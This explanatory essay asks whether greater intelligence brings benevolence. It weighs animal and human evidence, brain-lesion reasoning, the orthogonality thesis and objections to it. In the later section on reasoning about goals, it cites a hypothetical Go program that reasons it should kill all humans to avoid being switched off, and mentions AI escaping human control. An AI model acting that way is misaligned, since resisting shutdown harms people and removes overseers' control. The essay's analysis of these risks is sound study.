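# What the minds we know can and cannot show about intelligence and benevolence

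## Three kinds of claim about minds, and the cases we have

Philosophers have long asked whether a mind that reasons and plans well will also care about others, and if so, whether that is a law about minds or a feature of the particular minds on this planet. Artificial intelligence has made the question practical, because several companies are trying to build superintelligence, which Nick Bostrom defined in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) as an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. Nobody can yet observe how such a machine treats people, so predictions rely on the minds we know or on general ideas about what minds could be like.

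A common hopeful argument is that the most intelligent animals care for one another, so a more intelligent machine will care too. A common pessimistic argument is that most possible minds would not care about us, so the machine will not either.

People do argue in roughly these ways. According to *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), the economist Scott Sumner thinks agents become more ethical as they become more intelligent, and is cautiously optimistic that this will continue past the human level. Sumner was probably thinking of human history, but the post adds that the animal kingdom ought to show the same pattern, starting with the single cells whose cooperation produced multicellular life. In *Solace*, the consultant Alan D. Thompson (2025) argues from gifted children to language models and concludes that "the smarter someone is, the kinder they tend to be". *We Are Nowhere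 Near AGI. That's Bad for Animal Rights* reaches a similar conclusion from biology. It argues that humans and other animals apparently became intelligent by simulating the feelings of those around them, so an AI that gets smarter may well get more empathic too. That post was prompted by an interview with Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the company Safe Superintelligence (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). Sutskever made the narrower suggestion that an AI that cares about sentient life may be easier to build than one that cares about human life alone.

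On the pessimistic side, *The Problem* sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI holds that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for humans, and compares the situation to a lottery in which most tickets lose. The short version of its argument depends on this count of possible goals, but the full version does not, because it also gives reasons based on how developers train AI systems.

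Both short arguments are missing a step between premise and conclusion. The hopeful one starts from a handful of animals and draws a conclusion about a machine. The claim that every intelligent mind cares for others would supply the missing step, but a handful of animals cannot establish a claim about every mind. The weaker claim that most intelligent minds care for others would make the conclusion likely if "most" includes machines, but then someone has to show that animals are a fair guide to machines.

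Even if nearly all possible minds are uncaring, as the pessimistic argument holds, we can infer little about the machine unless its builders pick from the possible minds more or less at random. Most possible arrangements of bricks are heaps, but bricklayers still build walls. AI developers may have much less control over their product than bricklayers do (MIRI certainly thinks so), but to establish that we would have to examine the developers and their methods rather than count possible minds.

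### Intelligence, final goals and benevolence

In this dispute, *intelligence* means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* uses nearly the same definition, taken from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Neither definition specifies which goals, so a brilliant poisoner counts as intelligent. The definition should leave kindness out, because including it would settle whether intelligence and benevolence are linked before anyone had looked at actual minds.

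*Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019) comes close to doing just that. It reserves the term "full-spectrum" for an intelligence that can understand every subjective point of view, and argues that such an intelligence, if rational, will aim at the wellbeing of sentient beings in general. That may be true, but a machine that outplans every human and cares about none of them would not be a counterexample, because it would not count as full-spectrum. The post grants that AIs without sentience could still have large effects on the world, and the pessimists' worry covers those machines too.

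A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Most people want money for what it buys, so money is not one of their final goals, while freedom from pain usually is. In the case of a machine the word "goal" need not imply feelings. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which steers every game towards a win whatever the opponent does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, on the website that accompanies their book about superintelligence, imagine an AI whose one final goal is to make tiny titanium cubes. Greater intelligence, they argue in If Anyone Builds It's *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, would make this AI better at producing cubes. It would have no reason to exchange cubes for friendship or justice, since the exchange would not yield more cubes. (They expect real AI systems to have a messy mixture of drives,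 so the cube-maker is a device for separating means from ends and not a forecast.)

*Benevolence* is having the welfare of others among one's final goals. It may extend only to some others, as when an animal is devoted to its own group but eats animals outside it. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* applies this distinction to the hopeful argument. It gives a chance of over 90 percent that the entities who come to dominate the world will cooperate and have an ethical system at least as advanced as ours, but it expresses much less confidence that their cooperation will include humans.

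Helpful behaviour is evidence of benevolence, but a baker who feeds a whole town may be doing it for the money. Animals present the same difficulty, and we can't ask them about their motives. *Levels of Empathy in Apes and Humans* describes apes that wrap an arm around a companion who has just lost a fight, which looks very much like concern. It also describes young apes that exploit their mothers' sensitivity to their distress, throwing tantrums to upset them and get more attention. MIRI similarly points out that a trainer can teach a tiger not to attack without making it want the trainer to thrive.

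Knowledge of morality is also separate from benevolence, at least in meaning. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, observes that a smarter agent should, other things being equal, know more and reason better about morality, as about any subject. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists and intellectuals supported Nazi Germany. Bostrom had accepted much of this two decades earlier. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans at ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its designers would still have to decide what it initially wanted.

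Philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral knowledge brings with it the motive to act morally. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) describes the two camps. Followers of David Hume think an agent can have any desires, however much it learns, while followers of Immanuel Kant think new knowledge should change what a rational being wants, until all rational beings want the same things. Using separate words for knowing and wanting means that a Kantian has to argue for the link between them instead of assuming it, but it doesn't settle the dispute in Hume's favor.

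Thompson mostly assumes it. Much of the evidence about machines in *Solace* comes from the Defining Issues Test, which scores how far a person's reasoning about moral dilemmas rests on general principles. GPT-4 scored 55.68, above two exceptionally gifted children (50 and 48) and the average for university students (44.1). The older GPT-3 scored 29.84. These are striking scores for moral reasoning, but Thompson reads them as a sign of kindness, which a written test cannot show. As MIRI points out, an AI can answer an ethics test the way its developers want without having human values.

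### Existence, universal and distributional claims

With the terms fixed, the claims that people make about intelligence and benevolence fall into three kinds, and each kind calls for different evidence.

| Kind of claim | Form | Example | What proves it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence claim | At least one mind with traits A and B exists, or could exist | A highly intelligent mind that is not benevolent could exist | One real case, or a demonstration that nothing rules the combination out | A demonstration that the combination is impossible; failing to find a case is not enough |
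| Universal claim | Every mind with trait A has trait B | All highly intelligent minds are benevolent | An argument that A brings B with it in any mind whatever | One mind with A and without B |
| Distributional claim | In a stated population, a certain share of the minds with trait A have trait B | Most of the highly intelligent AI systems that people build will be benevolent | A fair sample of the population, or good knowledge of the process that produces it (these give strong support, seldom proof) | The same sort of evidence pointing to a different share; one exception is not enough |

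To deny that all intelligent minds are benevolent is to assert that at least one is not, so a single case can settle both the universal claim and the existence claim. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, is a claim about what could exist. Distributional claims are much harder to establish or refute.

It is easy to slip from one kind of claim to another. Thompson describes intelligence and goodness as "united, inseparable", which is a universal claim, and then discusses Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had an IQ of 167. Thompson blames early trauma and calls such cases rare. This is a good defence of the claim that smarter people *tend* to be kinder, but one exception, whatever its cause, is enough to disprove the universal claim.

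Pessimists can make the same mistake. If Anyone Builds It's *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?* lists reasons to doubt that every mind ends up kind, including that human kindness seems to depend on details of human biology and ancestry. A reader who accepts all of them has strong reason to doubt the universal claim, but still has no estimate of how many AI systems will turn out kind. Yudkowsky and Soares make a forecast when they answer "Probably not" to the question of whether AIs would grow kinder as they grow smarter. That forecast needs separate support, and they offer some, mainly about the differences between evolution and the training of neural networks.

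A distributional claim is also incomplete unless it specifies a population. "Most intelligent minds are benevolent" could be about the animals on Earth, every mind that evolution produces anywhere in the universe, all possible minds, or the AI systems people will build. It might well be true of one of these populations and false of another. Yudkowsky and Soares give different answers for different populations. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that they would be saddened, though not shocked, if only about 1 percent of the aliens humanity met were the sort to care about other species. They think such care is much more likely in an alien society than in an AI trained on artificial tasks and on predicting human text. Nobody has measured either quantity, but each guess is about a definite population.

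Even for "the AI systems people will build", it matters whether the claim covers the next five years or the next five hundred, and whether it counts designs or running copies. Few people would be reassured by a world with a thousand kind systems and one unkind system more powerful than all of them, even though that world would satisfy "most AI systems are benevolent".

### The intelligent animals we can study

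The animals people usually consider highly intelligent are humans, the other apes, elephants, whales, dolphins, crows, parrots, and octopuses. The cutoff is partly a matter of taste, and some researchers would add monkeys or dogs.

Several of these animals show what looks like care. Apes console losers, and *What are animals thinking?* (Bhattacharjee, 2022) reports that orcas mourn their dead and that rats show kindness. Rats are seldom listed among the cleverest animals, so caring behaviour is not limited to the most intelligent ones. The list also includes evidence for pessimism. The Center on Long-Term Risk remarks that humans, the most intelligent animal, completely dominate the others whenever interests conflict, and even the hopeful *We Are Nowhere Near AGI. That's Bad for Animal Rights* acknowledges a record of more intelligent beings destroying less intelligent ones.

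Parrots and octopuses alone include hundreds of species, but because the cases are connected, they give us less data than hundreds of independent cases would.

Part of the connection is *shared ancestry*: two animals may have a trait because both inherited it from the same ancestor. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor roughly six or seven million years ago. If both species comfort the losers of fights, the most likely explanation is that this ancestor, or an earlier one, already did something similar. In that case consolation evolved only once, and the two species are not independent evidence about it. Apes, elephants and whales all inherited nursing from early mammals. Crows and parrots are more distant relatives, since the bird and mammal lines separated over 300 million years ago. The octopus is more distant still, and its last common ancestor with any animal that has a backbone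 lived more than 500 million years ago. The effective sample size, which is the number of unrelated cases that would be worth as much as the related ones we have, is far below the number of intelligent species.

The other connection is a *shared producing process*, which joins even the octopus to the rest. Natural selection made every animal on the list, by spreading the traits that helped animals leave more offspring. They all evolved on one planet, in bodies that had to find food, escape predators and reproduce. Two lineages that face the same problem can therefore evolve the same solution independently. We learn more from such a trait than from one that both lineages inherited, because it arose twice. But it arose both times under natural selection, so it cannot show what a different process would produce.

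*If Anyone Builds It* describes someone who has studied many biological arms but never seen a robot's. Since every arm they studied had soft skin and a supply of blood, they might expect all arms to have them. Robot arms don't, because skin and blood reflect what evolution finds easy to build. But robot arms do have joints, as biological arms do, because anything that has to reach and bend needs them. The comparison cannot show whether kindness is like blood or like joints. Studying more biological arms would not show which features are of which kind. For that, one has to know what each feature does, or look at an arm that something other than evolution made.

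## What a single case can prove

Whatever has happened can happen. Philosophers write this principle as p → ◇p, where ◇ means "it is possible that", and hardly anyone disputes it. One case can therefore settle an existence claim. For example, we can show that an intelligent mind can be benevolent by finding one that is.

The animals we know are related to one another, which greatly reduces the effective sample size, but this doesn't weaken a proof from a single case. If Ann is intelligent and benevolent, then at least one intelligent, benevolent mind exists. The argument depends only on Ann, so a twin who is just as clever and kind would neither strengthen nor weaken it, though she could serve as the example instead.

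A second case helps only if we might be wrong about the first. Ann might be a fraud, but even then her twin would add little assurance, because whatever fooled us about Ann could easily fool us about her sister.

### Kind humans and callous ones

One benevolent human refutes the claim that no intelligent mind is benevolent, and one brilliant, callous human refutes the claim that every mind of human intelligence is benevolent. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Armstrong describes Darwin as very humanitarian, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun as amoral and Newton as vindictive. A few scientists did real evil, including Ted Kaczynski and Shirō Ishii, the army doctor who ran Japan's biological-warfare experiments on prisoners.

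Armstrong also takes the list as a hint that high intelligence has no strong effect on people's ethics. The list is weak evidence for that claim about people in general, because Armstrong chose the names. A hand-picked list could look just as varied even if intelligence made people much kinder on average. To find out whether it does, we would need measurements on ordinary samples of people.

Armstrong's second argument also draws on human variety, which includes saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and people who enjoyed public executions. Armstrong argues that if any human ever had a certain goal, and if we can build AI at all, then we could build a human-level AI with that goal. The clearest route is whole brain emulation, a digital copy of a particular person's brain, which would presumably have that person's goals. The reasons are weaker for other designs. Evolution has already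 produced minds like ours, so a similar process could do it again, and engineers are likely to imitate the only general intelligence they know.

Some of the goals Armstrong considers go beyond any that a human has had. Developers could reward an artificial saint for ever more saintly behaviour. They could take a mind like that of a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives but never meets the people saved, and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". Or, since people with a gun to their heads will work hard at almost any task, they could build an AI in which one part threatens another. Armstrong needs steps like these to defend a version of the orthogonality thesis, but they are not existence proofs, since nobody has observed the resulting minds. Armstrong admits that replacing the charity worker's goal with paperclips is speculative.

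Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to want what their developers intend), use the human case differently. They think alignment researchers have spent too much effort on idealised agents, such as a machine that makes as many diamonds as possible, with little evidence that this work would lead anywhere. Some real people care about diamonds, and others care about dogs. Something in each person's brain and history made them care, so an explanation certainly exists, though nobody knows it yet. Turner and Pope describe humans as computers made of protein. If an alien revealed that such computers had human values, they think many researchers should make it their top priority to find out how the computers got them.

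They explicitly reject the argument that because people turn out fairly well, a slightly superhuman machine will too. They say they want to understand the mechanism well enough to build minds with whatever values they choose. This seems the right way to use a single case, since researchers can learn from it where to find an answer but not what the answer is.

Turner and Pope argue that developers could copy the process by which a child comes to care about others, which takes place within one lifetime. A common objection is that evolution gave humans empathy for reasons that will not apply to an AI. They reply that developers don't have to repeat evolution, just as the Wright brothers did not have to breed birds. They concede that human values may be too tangled for researchers to learn much from them yet. Their reasoning also applies to Ishii. Something must explain how a human brain ended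 up without care for those prisoners, and anyone who hopes to copy the human process would want to know what went differently.

### What brain injuries show about separate abilities

Neuropsychologists have argued for decades about what single cases prove. They study people with brain injuries to find out which mental abilities depend on which. A patient who has lost one ability and kept another shows a *single dissociation*. If a second patient has the reverse pattern, the two cases form a *double dissociation*.

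Davies's *Double Dissociation* describes the best-known pair of cases, which involves memory. In the 1960s the dominant theory was that new memories reach long-term storage by way of short-term memory. The patient HM fitted this theory. After surgeons removed parts of the temporal lobes on both sides of his brain, he could still repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits after a severe head injury, yet learned new material at a normal rate. When the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard about KF, he replied that this was "theoretically impossible". KF's case contradicted the theory, and more patients like HM would not have rescued it.

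HM's case alone could not have shown that short-term and long-term memory are separate, because long-term storage might be harder for the brain. Shallice gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would conclude from this that the brain has a separate system for rare words, since rare words are harder to read.

A double dissociation can deal with this problem. Suppose two tasks draw on a single mental resource, and having more of it never makes anyone worse at either task. If patient A beats patient B at the first task, A must have more of the resource, so B cannot beat A at the second. Two patients who each beat the other at one task therefore refute the single-resource theory. As Davies explains, the patients must be compared with each other. If one patient merely does better at the first task than at the second, and the other patient does the reverse,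 the cause could still be mild damage and severe damage to the same system.

The same reasoning refutes the strictest form of the hopeful argument, that more intelligence never comes with less kindness. One callous genius and one kind person of ordinary intelligence are enough to disprove it, but they don't disprove the looser claim that smarter people *tend* to be kinder.

Two abilities that patients lose *together* may have nothing in common but a blood supply, so the joint loss is unreliable evidence that the abilities are related. Strokes follow blood vessels and therefore tend to damage the same neighbouring regions of the brain together. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, tested how far this misleads researchers, using scans of 581 stroke patients. They simulated deficits caused by damage to areas they had chosen, then checked whether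 the standard statistical method would find those areas. In one test, damage to either of two areas caused the deficit. The method placed the critical region mostly outside both, with its centre in a different lobe.

Studying more patients does not correct the error, as Mah and colleagues point out, because the new patients have the same arrangement of blood vessels. *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* adds that if two regions are never damaged separately, this kind of study can never tell their functions apart. Intelligence and care might likewise go together in apes, elephants and whales merely because of shared ancestry.

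Researchers also disagree about how much a double dissociation shows. Many once read it as near-proof that the brain has a separate mechanism for each ability. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. This is a perfect double dissociation, yet people don't have separate digestive systems for the two foods. Both go through the same system and differ in some small chemical step. A back-up strategy can also produce the pattern. Healthy people use their right hand and their legs both to pick fruit and to write on a blackboard. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write with it, while someone with injured legs can write sitting down but can't pick fruit.

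Computer models have strengthened the objection. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a simulated neural network that has a single mechanism but still produces apparent double dissociations. These are the extremes of the ordinary variation in its performance, so a researcher who looks for striking cases will find some. *Commentary on Thomas* explains how other models get a similar result from one connected system in which different kinds of word depend more on different parts. The dispute continues, and *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) treats double dissociation as a possible effect of changes in how a distributed system is controlled.

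Kadlec and van Rooij endorse an earlier proof that a *reversed association* is enough to infer at least two underlying processes. A reversed association occurs when performance on two tasks rises together across some conditions and moves in opposite directions across others. Davies holds that an ordinary double dissociation can shift the balance between competing theories, as other scientific evidence does, but does not prove that there are separate mechanisms. This middle position seems reasonable.

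Even if all these objections are right, KF still lost one kind of memory and kept the other, which shows that one can exist without the other. Likewise, a callous genius shows that a human can be highly intelligent without being benevolent, but not that the brain has separate parts for thinking and caring. The two may share nearly all their machinery, and the callous genius may lack only a small component that caring needs. In that case, a developer who had built the intelligence would have built most of what caring requires, but the system could still lack benevolence because that component was missing.

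### Describing the case correctly

An existence proof is only as good as the description of its case. In his own list, Armstrong qualifies the example of Einstein, calling him humanitarian "outside of his private life". Most human kindness is limited in some way. A man who would die for his children but ignores everybody else proves only that a mind can care about its own children, which offers little reassurance to anyone worried about superintelligence.

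People who devote themselves to animal welfare are a more useful case, because they seem to care about creatures that are far weaker than they are and cannot repay them. Some may mainly want their friends' approval, but it would be surprising if all of them did, and one sincere person is enough to prove the existence claim.

Ishii's crimes show that he did not care about his prisoners, but they do not show that he cared about nobody. A murderer who loves his daughter is still benevolent in a narrow way. His case therefore refutes the claim that every intelligent human cares about all other people, but not the weaker claim that every intelligent human cares about someone. Refuting the weaker claim would require a person with no benevolence at all, which is much harder to document from a biography.

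### From one case to similar ones

Even a well-described case may prove less than it appears to, because "possible" has several meanings. A thing is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, and possible for engineers if they could build it with the knowledge, money and time they have. A kind human shows that an intelligent, benevolent mind is possible in the first two senses. It doesn't show that engineers could build such a mind, because evolution and an upbringing produced this one. Armstrong distinguishes whether an agent can exist from whether we could build it, and grants that the paper's arguments make the second more likely without proving it. Brain emulation would show that we could build such a mind, but nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

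To get from a human to a machine of some other design, we have to reason from an observed case to one that is merely similar. The philosopher Sonia Roca-Royes (2017), in *Similarity and Possibility*, argues that this is how we know about many possibilities that have never come true. You know that your desk could break, although it never has, because similar desks have broken. Roca-Royes (2023), in *Inductive Knowability of the Modal*, sets out the steps:

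1. Another table was wooden, and later it broke.
2. What happens is possible, so that table could break.
3. Nature is uniform, so wooden tables in general can break.
4. Your desk is a wooden table, so it could break.

All the risk is in step 3, which works only if being a wooden table is the right kind of similarity for a conclusion about breaking. Roca-Royes calls a property that supports such an inference an *epistemic anchor*. Not every shared property is one. Some animals are naturally purple and cows are animals, but we cannot conclude that a cow could be naturally purple, because "animal" is too broad a category and no known mammal has natural purple pigment. If about 80 percent of furred species had purple members, along with members of every colour that cows do have, being a furred mammal would be a good enough anchor, and we could know that a brown cow might have been purple. The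 evidence we actually have doesn't settle whether purple cows are possible.

By this standard, a kind human is good evidence that another human could have been kind, and fairly good evidence about an exact copy of a human brain. It is harder to draw conclusions about a neural network of a quite different design, because we don't know which shared property matters. If it is general intelligence, the network has it too. But "intelligent" may be as broad a category for predicting kindness as "animal" is for predicting colour. Any two things share countless properties, so to pick the relevant one we need some idea of what makes humans care, which is the mechanism Turner and Pope want researchers to look for.

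Roca-Royes also observes that people can learn more in this way by making some possibilities actual. AI developers do this whenever they build a new kind of system. Laboratory demonstrations with AI models are also existence proofs, and these models resemble future machines much more closely than any human does.

### Far greater intelligence

All the human cases come from a narrow band of ability, so they can't refute claims about minds *far above* the human level. Ishii is not a counterexample to the claim that all such minds are benevolent, and the most saintly human is not a counterexample to the claim that none of them would care about us. Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis seems most vulnerable at that level, because people would have to produce a superintelligence by some process, such as letting an AI improve itself repeatedly, and that process might be unable to reach some goals.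 Armstrong thinks it very unlikely that all such machines would end up with the same few goals, but the argument for this is about designers and planning and relies little on human cases.

Power may shape a mind's values as much as intelligence does. People learn to get on with others who are roughly as strong as they are. Someone able from birth to destroy anyone who opposed them might grow up with very different values. Loving parents and animal lovers show that people can care about those much weaker than themselves, though they too grew up among equals.

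But a mechanism may still work at large sizes even if every known example is small. No bird can lift a ton, yet aircraft lift hundreds of tons using the same aerodynamics. Whether human kindness would scale up in this way depends on how it works.

### Method and price

The existence of birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but it didn't show people how to build an aeroplane, and for nearly all of human history nobody could. Wilbur Wright concluded from watching birds that they roll by changing the angle of their wingtips, but he learned this by studying how birds fly, not just from knowing that they do. Even then, the Wright brothers had to work out how to get the same effect from a wing made by hand.

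An existence proof also doesn't show how much money or time it would take to build the thing. Supporters of Turner and Pope's approach point out that people vary widely in how much they care about others, and that picking the kindest of a thousand takes little selection, only about ten rounds of keeping the kinder half, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This is a fair reason to think that a process that sometimes produces kindness could be made to produce more of it. But developers would have to run such a process in a machine and tell a kind result from one that merely behaves well, and the human cases don't show that they can do either. Suppose a benevolent superintelligence would cost a company ten times as much as an indifferent one and take three years longer to build. A competitor might build the indifferent one first, even though everything a kind human proves about what is possible would still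 be true.

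## The orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible

Human cases can't show what a mind far above the human level could want. The orthogonality thesis is the best-known attempt to answer that question by argument. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A search for good plans can serve any goal, so a superintelligence's only goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

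Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals. Having goals also takes processing power, because they only count as an agent's goals if they guide its decisions. And an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is about intelligence, not rationality in a richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on whether he is, because the thesis requires only that such a man could still be a superb planner.

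Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible. It does not imply that someone who knew how to build a superintelligence could easily give it a chosen goal. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom does claim that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That may well be right, but it needs its own evidence because the thesis doesn't support it.

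### Armstrong's ideal designer

Logical possibility is a weak standard that even a perpetual-motion machine may meet. Armstrong makes a stronger claim, about agents that could exist in our universe.

Armstrong considers the thesis false if taken literally, so he narrows it. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complicated to use. An agent that needs five planets' worth of material to write down its goal, or twenty years to check what the goal is, cannot function as an intelligent being. Armstrong claims only that highly intelligent agents with the remaining goals *can exist*.

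The argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical recipe for an ideal agent. AIXI collects as much of a reward signal as it can and works equally well for any signal, so we can tie the reward to paperclips or to human happiness. No real computer could run AIXI, but suppose something like it existed, wanted paperclips, and set out to design a real-world machine that would make as many as possible. It would design the best paperclip-maker that physics allows. Armstrong argues that this machine would be an intelligent agent with a strange goal, and that it could exist even though its designer could not.

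Someone who denies the restricted thesis has to say that for some goal G this ideal designer would fail. Armstrong lists what else they must say:

- No efficient agent with goal G can exist in the real world at all.
- A highly motivated human society, with a million years and huge resources, could not design one.
- Such a society could not efficiently pursue G itself, and neither could any alien society.
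- No pattern of rewards could train an efficient agent to follow G, and no evolutionary pressure could produce one.

Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, especially the one about human societies, which have organised themselves around some very odd goals. As Armstrong says, everything on the list follows from the first item, so the claims are not separate arguments. The list mainly shows how much someone who denies the thesis has to accept.

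The argument is weakest in its appeal to an ideal designer. The designer would build the best possible pursuer of G, but if something about G made real minds stupid, even the best possible one might not be very good at pursuing it. To rule this out, we need a reason to think that the ability to plan can be separated from goals in real machines as well as in ideal ones.

Armstrong offers a fairly good argument for the orthogonality thesis. Suppose engineers could build an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about what actions would lead to. They could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask about each option and pick the one that best served G. The pair would amount to a superintelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who denies the thesis has to say that nobody could ever build an oracle.

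Armstrong thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to AI designers that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. A real team will use particular methods and aim at a narrow range of goals, so knowing what could exist does little to help it predict what it will get.

### The strong form

The *Orthogonality Thesis* article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas in AI alignment, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that some possible mind makes paperclips for their own sake, since making paperclips is a manageable task. The strong form adds that this mind need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and that having a goal brings no difficulty beyond that of achieving it.

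Arbital illustrates this with aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People could easily work out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to harvest food. If the strong form is true, a machine that wants paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well as the people who want the money. If the aliens asked for a number of apples that was both even and odd, nobody could supply it, because the goal itself is impossible.

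Someone could accept the weak form and reject the strong one. Perhaps a paperclip-maker could exist, but only with a blind spot that kept it from noticing how pointless paperclips are and also made it worse at planning. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in Arbital's comments that 99 percent confidence was far too high if the thesis covers highly efficient minds. He worried, among other things, that only some goals may survive in a powerful system that retrains itself, such as goals about the system's own sense data, which are easier to supervise. He thought human values were much more likely to be lost than the goal of making paperclips, so most failures of the thesis would be bad news.

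The strong form of the orthogonality thesis is good news as well as bad, because it means that a mind that wants people to flourish can be as capable as one that wants paperclips. Arbital concludes that people could build a nice AI, but that if they try and fail, the AI will not become nice by itself.

### Two to the trillionth power chances

One reason to think that so many combinations are possible is the number of possible minds. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky considers all the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less. Each of these two to the trillionth power minds is a chance for a claim about all of them to be false, and for a claim that at least one has some property to be true. Yudkowsky concludes that we should resist saying that all minds do something, or that none do.

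This is good advice, particularly since people often arrive at such claims by imagining what they would do in the machine's place. But the number of possible designs does not by itself determine the probability that at least one breaks a proposed law about minds. Suppose each of N designs independently had a probability p of breaking the law. The probability that none of them broke it would be (1 − p)^N, which is practically zero for an N this large unless p is unimaginably small.

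But the designs are not independent. If there is a reason why minds must obey the law, it applies to every design, so p is zero for all of them. For example, no mind can square the circle with ruler and compass, however many try. The related animals posed the same problem on a smaller scale.

Arbital largely accepts this. A sceptic could use the same reasoning to show that some possible minds believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Perhaps some do, but they might be weak, defective or hard to build. Arbital therefore grants that, for anyone not already convinced, the size of the space of possible minds supports at best an "ultraweak" version of the thesis. Arbital's shorter entry *Mind design space is wide* notes that the size of the space does not stop us thinking about what most minds are like.

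A better argument goes back to David Hume. A mind can work out how many paperclips a plan would produce, which is a question of fact, without deciding whether paperclips are worth having. A mind that aims to make paperclips need not get any fact wrong, unlike a mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5, whose plans will suffer for the error sooner or later.

### Could reason rule out some goals?

The thesis is false in a way that should comfort us only if it is impossible for intelligent minds to have bad goals, much as it is impossible to square the circle. Philosophers have tried several times to find a principle that would make it so.

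The most ambitious comes from Alan Gewirth, whose argument runs roughly as follows:

1. I act for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and well-being to pursue it.
3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods, and claim a right to them.
4. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes, so I must grant the same right to every other such agent.

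The argument's final step moves from my own rights to everyone's, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*. By this argument, an agent that rejects the conclusion contradicts itself. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, hopes the argument will bind AI systems as firmly as geometry does. An error-free proof, Kornai says, would trump the orthogonality thesis for any AI able to follow it.

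Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, used a computer to check a version of Gewirth's proof. It went through only after they added premises, including that being an agent is an essential property of any agent, that an agent ought to pursue whatever it necessarily regards as good, and that whatever ought to be so ought to be possible. The check showed that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true, so one can still doubt that valuing a thing creates an obligation.

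Even if the proof were flawless, an AI could see that it was contradicting itself and not mind. Kornai admits that the pain of contradicting oneself is relatively mild and that people live with it all the time. An AI might also fail to recognise humans as agents. *Safety without alignment* (Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori, 2023) still treats it as an open problem whether reason should override the passions in an AI's design, and describes much of its proposal as a research plan.

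Even if Kornai's argument succeeded, it would not show that an AI would be benevolent. Gewirth's principle would at most stop an AI from violating our rights, and Kornai explicitly does not assume that the AI would work for humanity's benefit. An AI that made paperclips and always left us alone would satisfy the principle.

A more modest argument is that an intelligent mind would reconsider a silly goal and drop it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for "instrumental" intelligence, which is skill at reaching given goals. But they think that a machine able to escape human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that works out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve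 its chances. They ask why it should be able to work this out, but not to consider that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program can consider that thought but has no reason to accept it. A mind needs a standard to judge one goal better than another, and its standard is its present goal. A paperclip-maker using that standard will nearly always keep its goal, just as the maker of titanium cubes had no reason to give up cubes for friendship.

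Häggström describes an exception. A stronger AI might threaten to smash the paperclip-maker and destroy every paperclip it finds, but promise to maintain 10^17 paperclips if the paperclip-maker adopts a new goal. The paperclip-maker would then change its goal because doing so would leave more paperclips in existence. Dung similarly distinguishes the ability to revise a goal from a motive to do so.

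Müller and Cannon point out that people revise their goals. Dung answers that a machine's final goal may be more like our drive to breathe or eat, which we don't revise, or that AI systems may differ from humans in this respect. Häggström thinks people change their goals partly because they don't see clearly what they want.

Häggström also concedes that the reply to Müller and Cannon is a little circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal. This would be a serious fault in a forecast about real AI systems, which may have no such goal, but it matters less for a claim about what is possible. To refute the thesis, Müller and Cannon would have to show that a general intelligence must revise a bad goal, and they only give reasons to think that it could.

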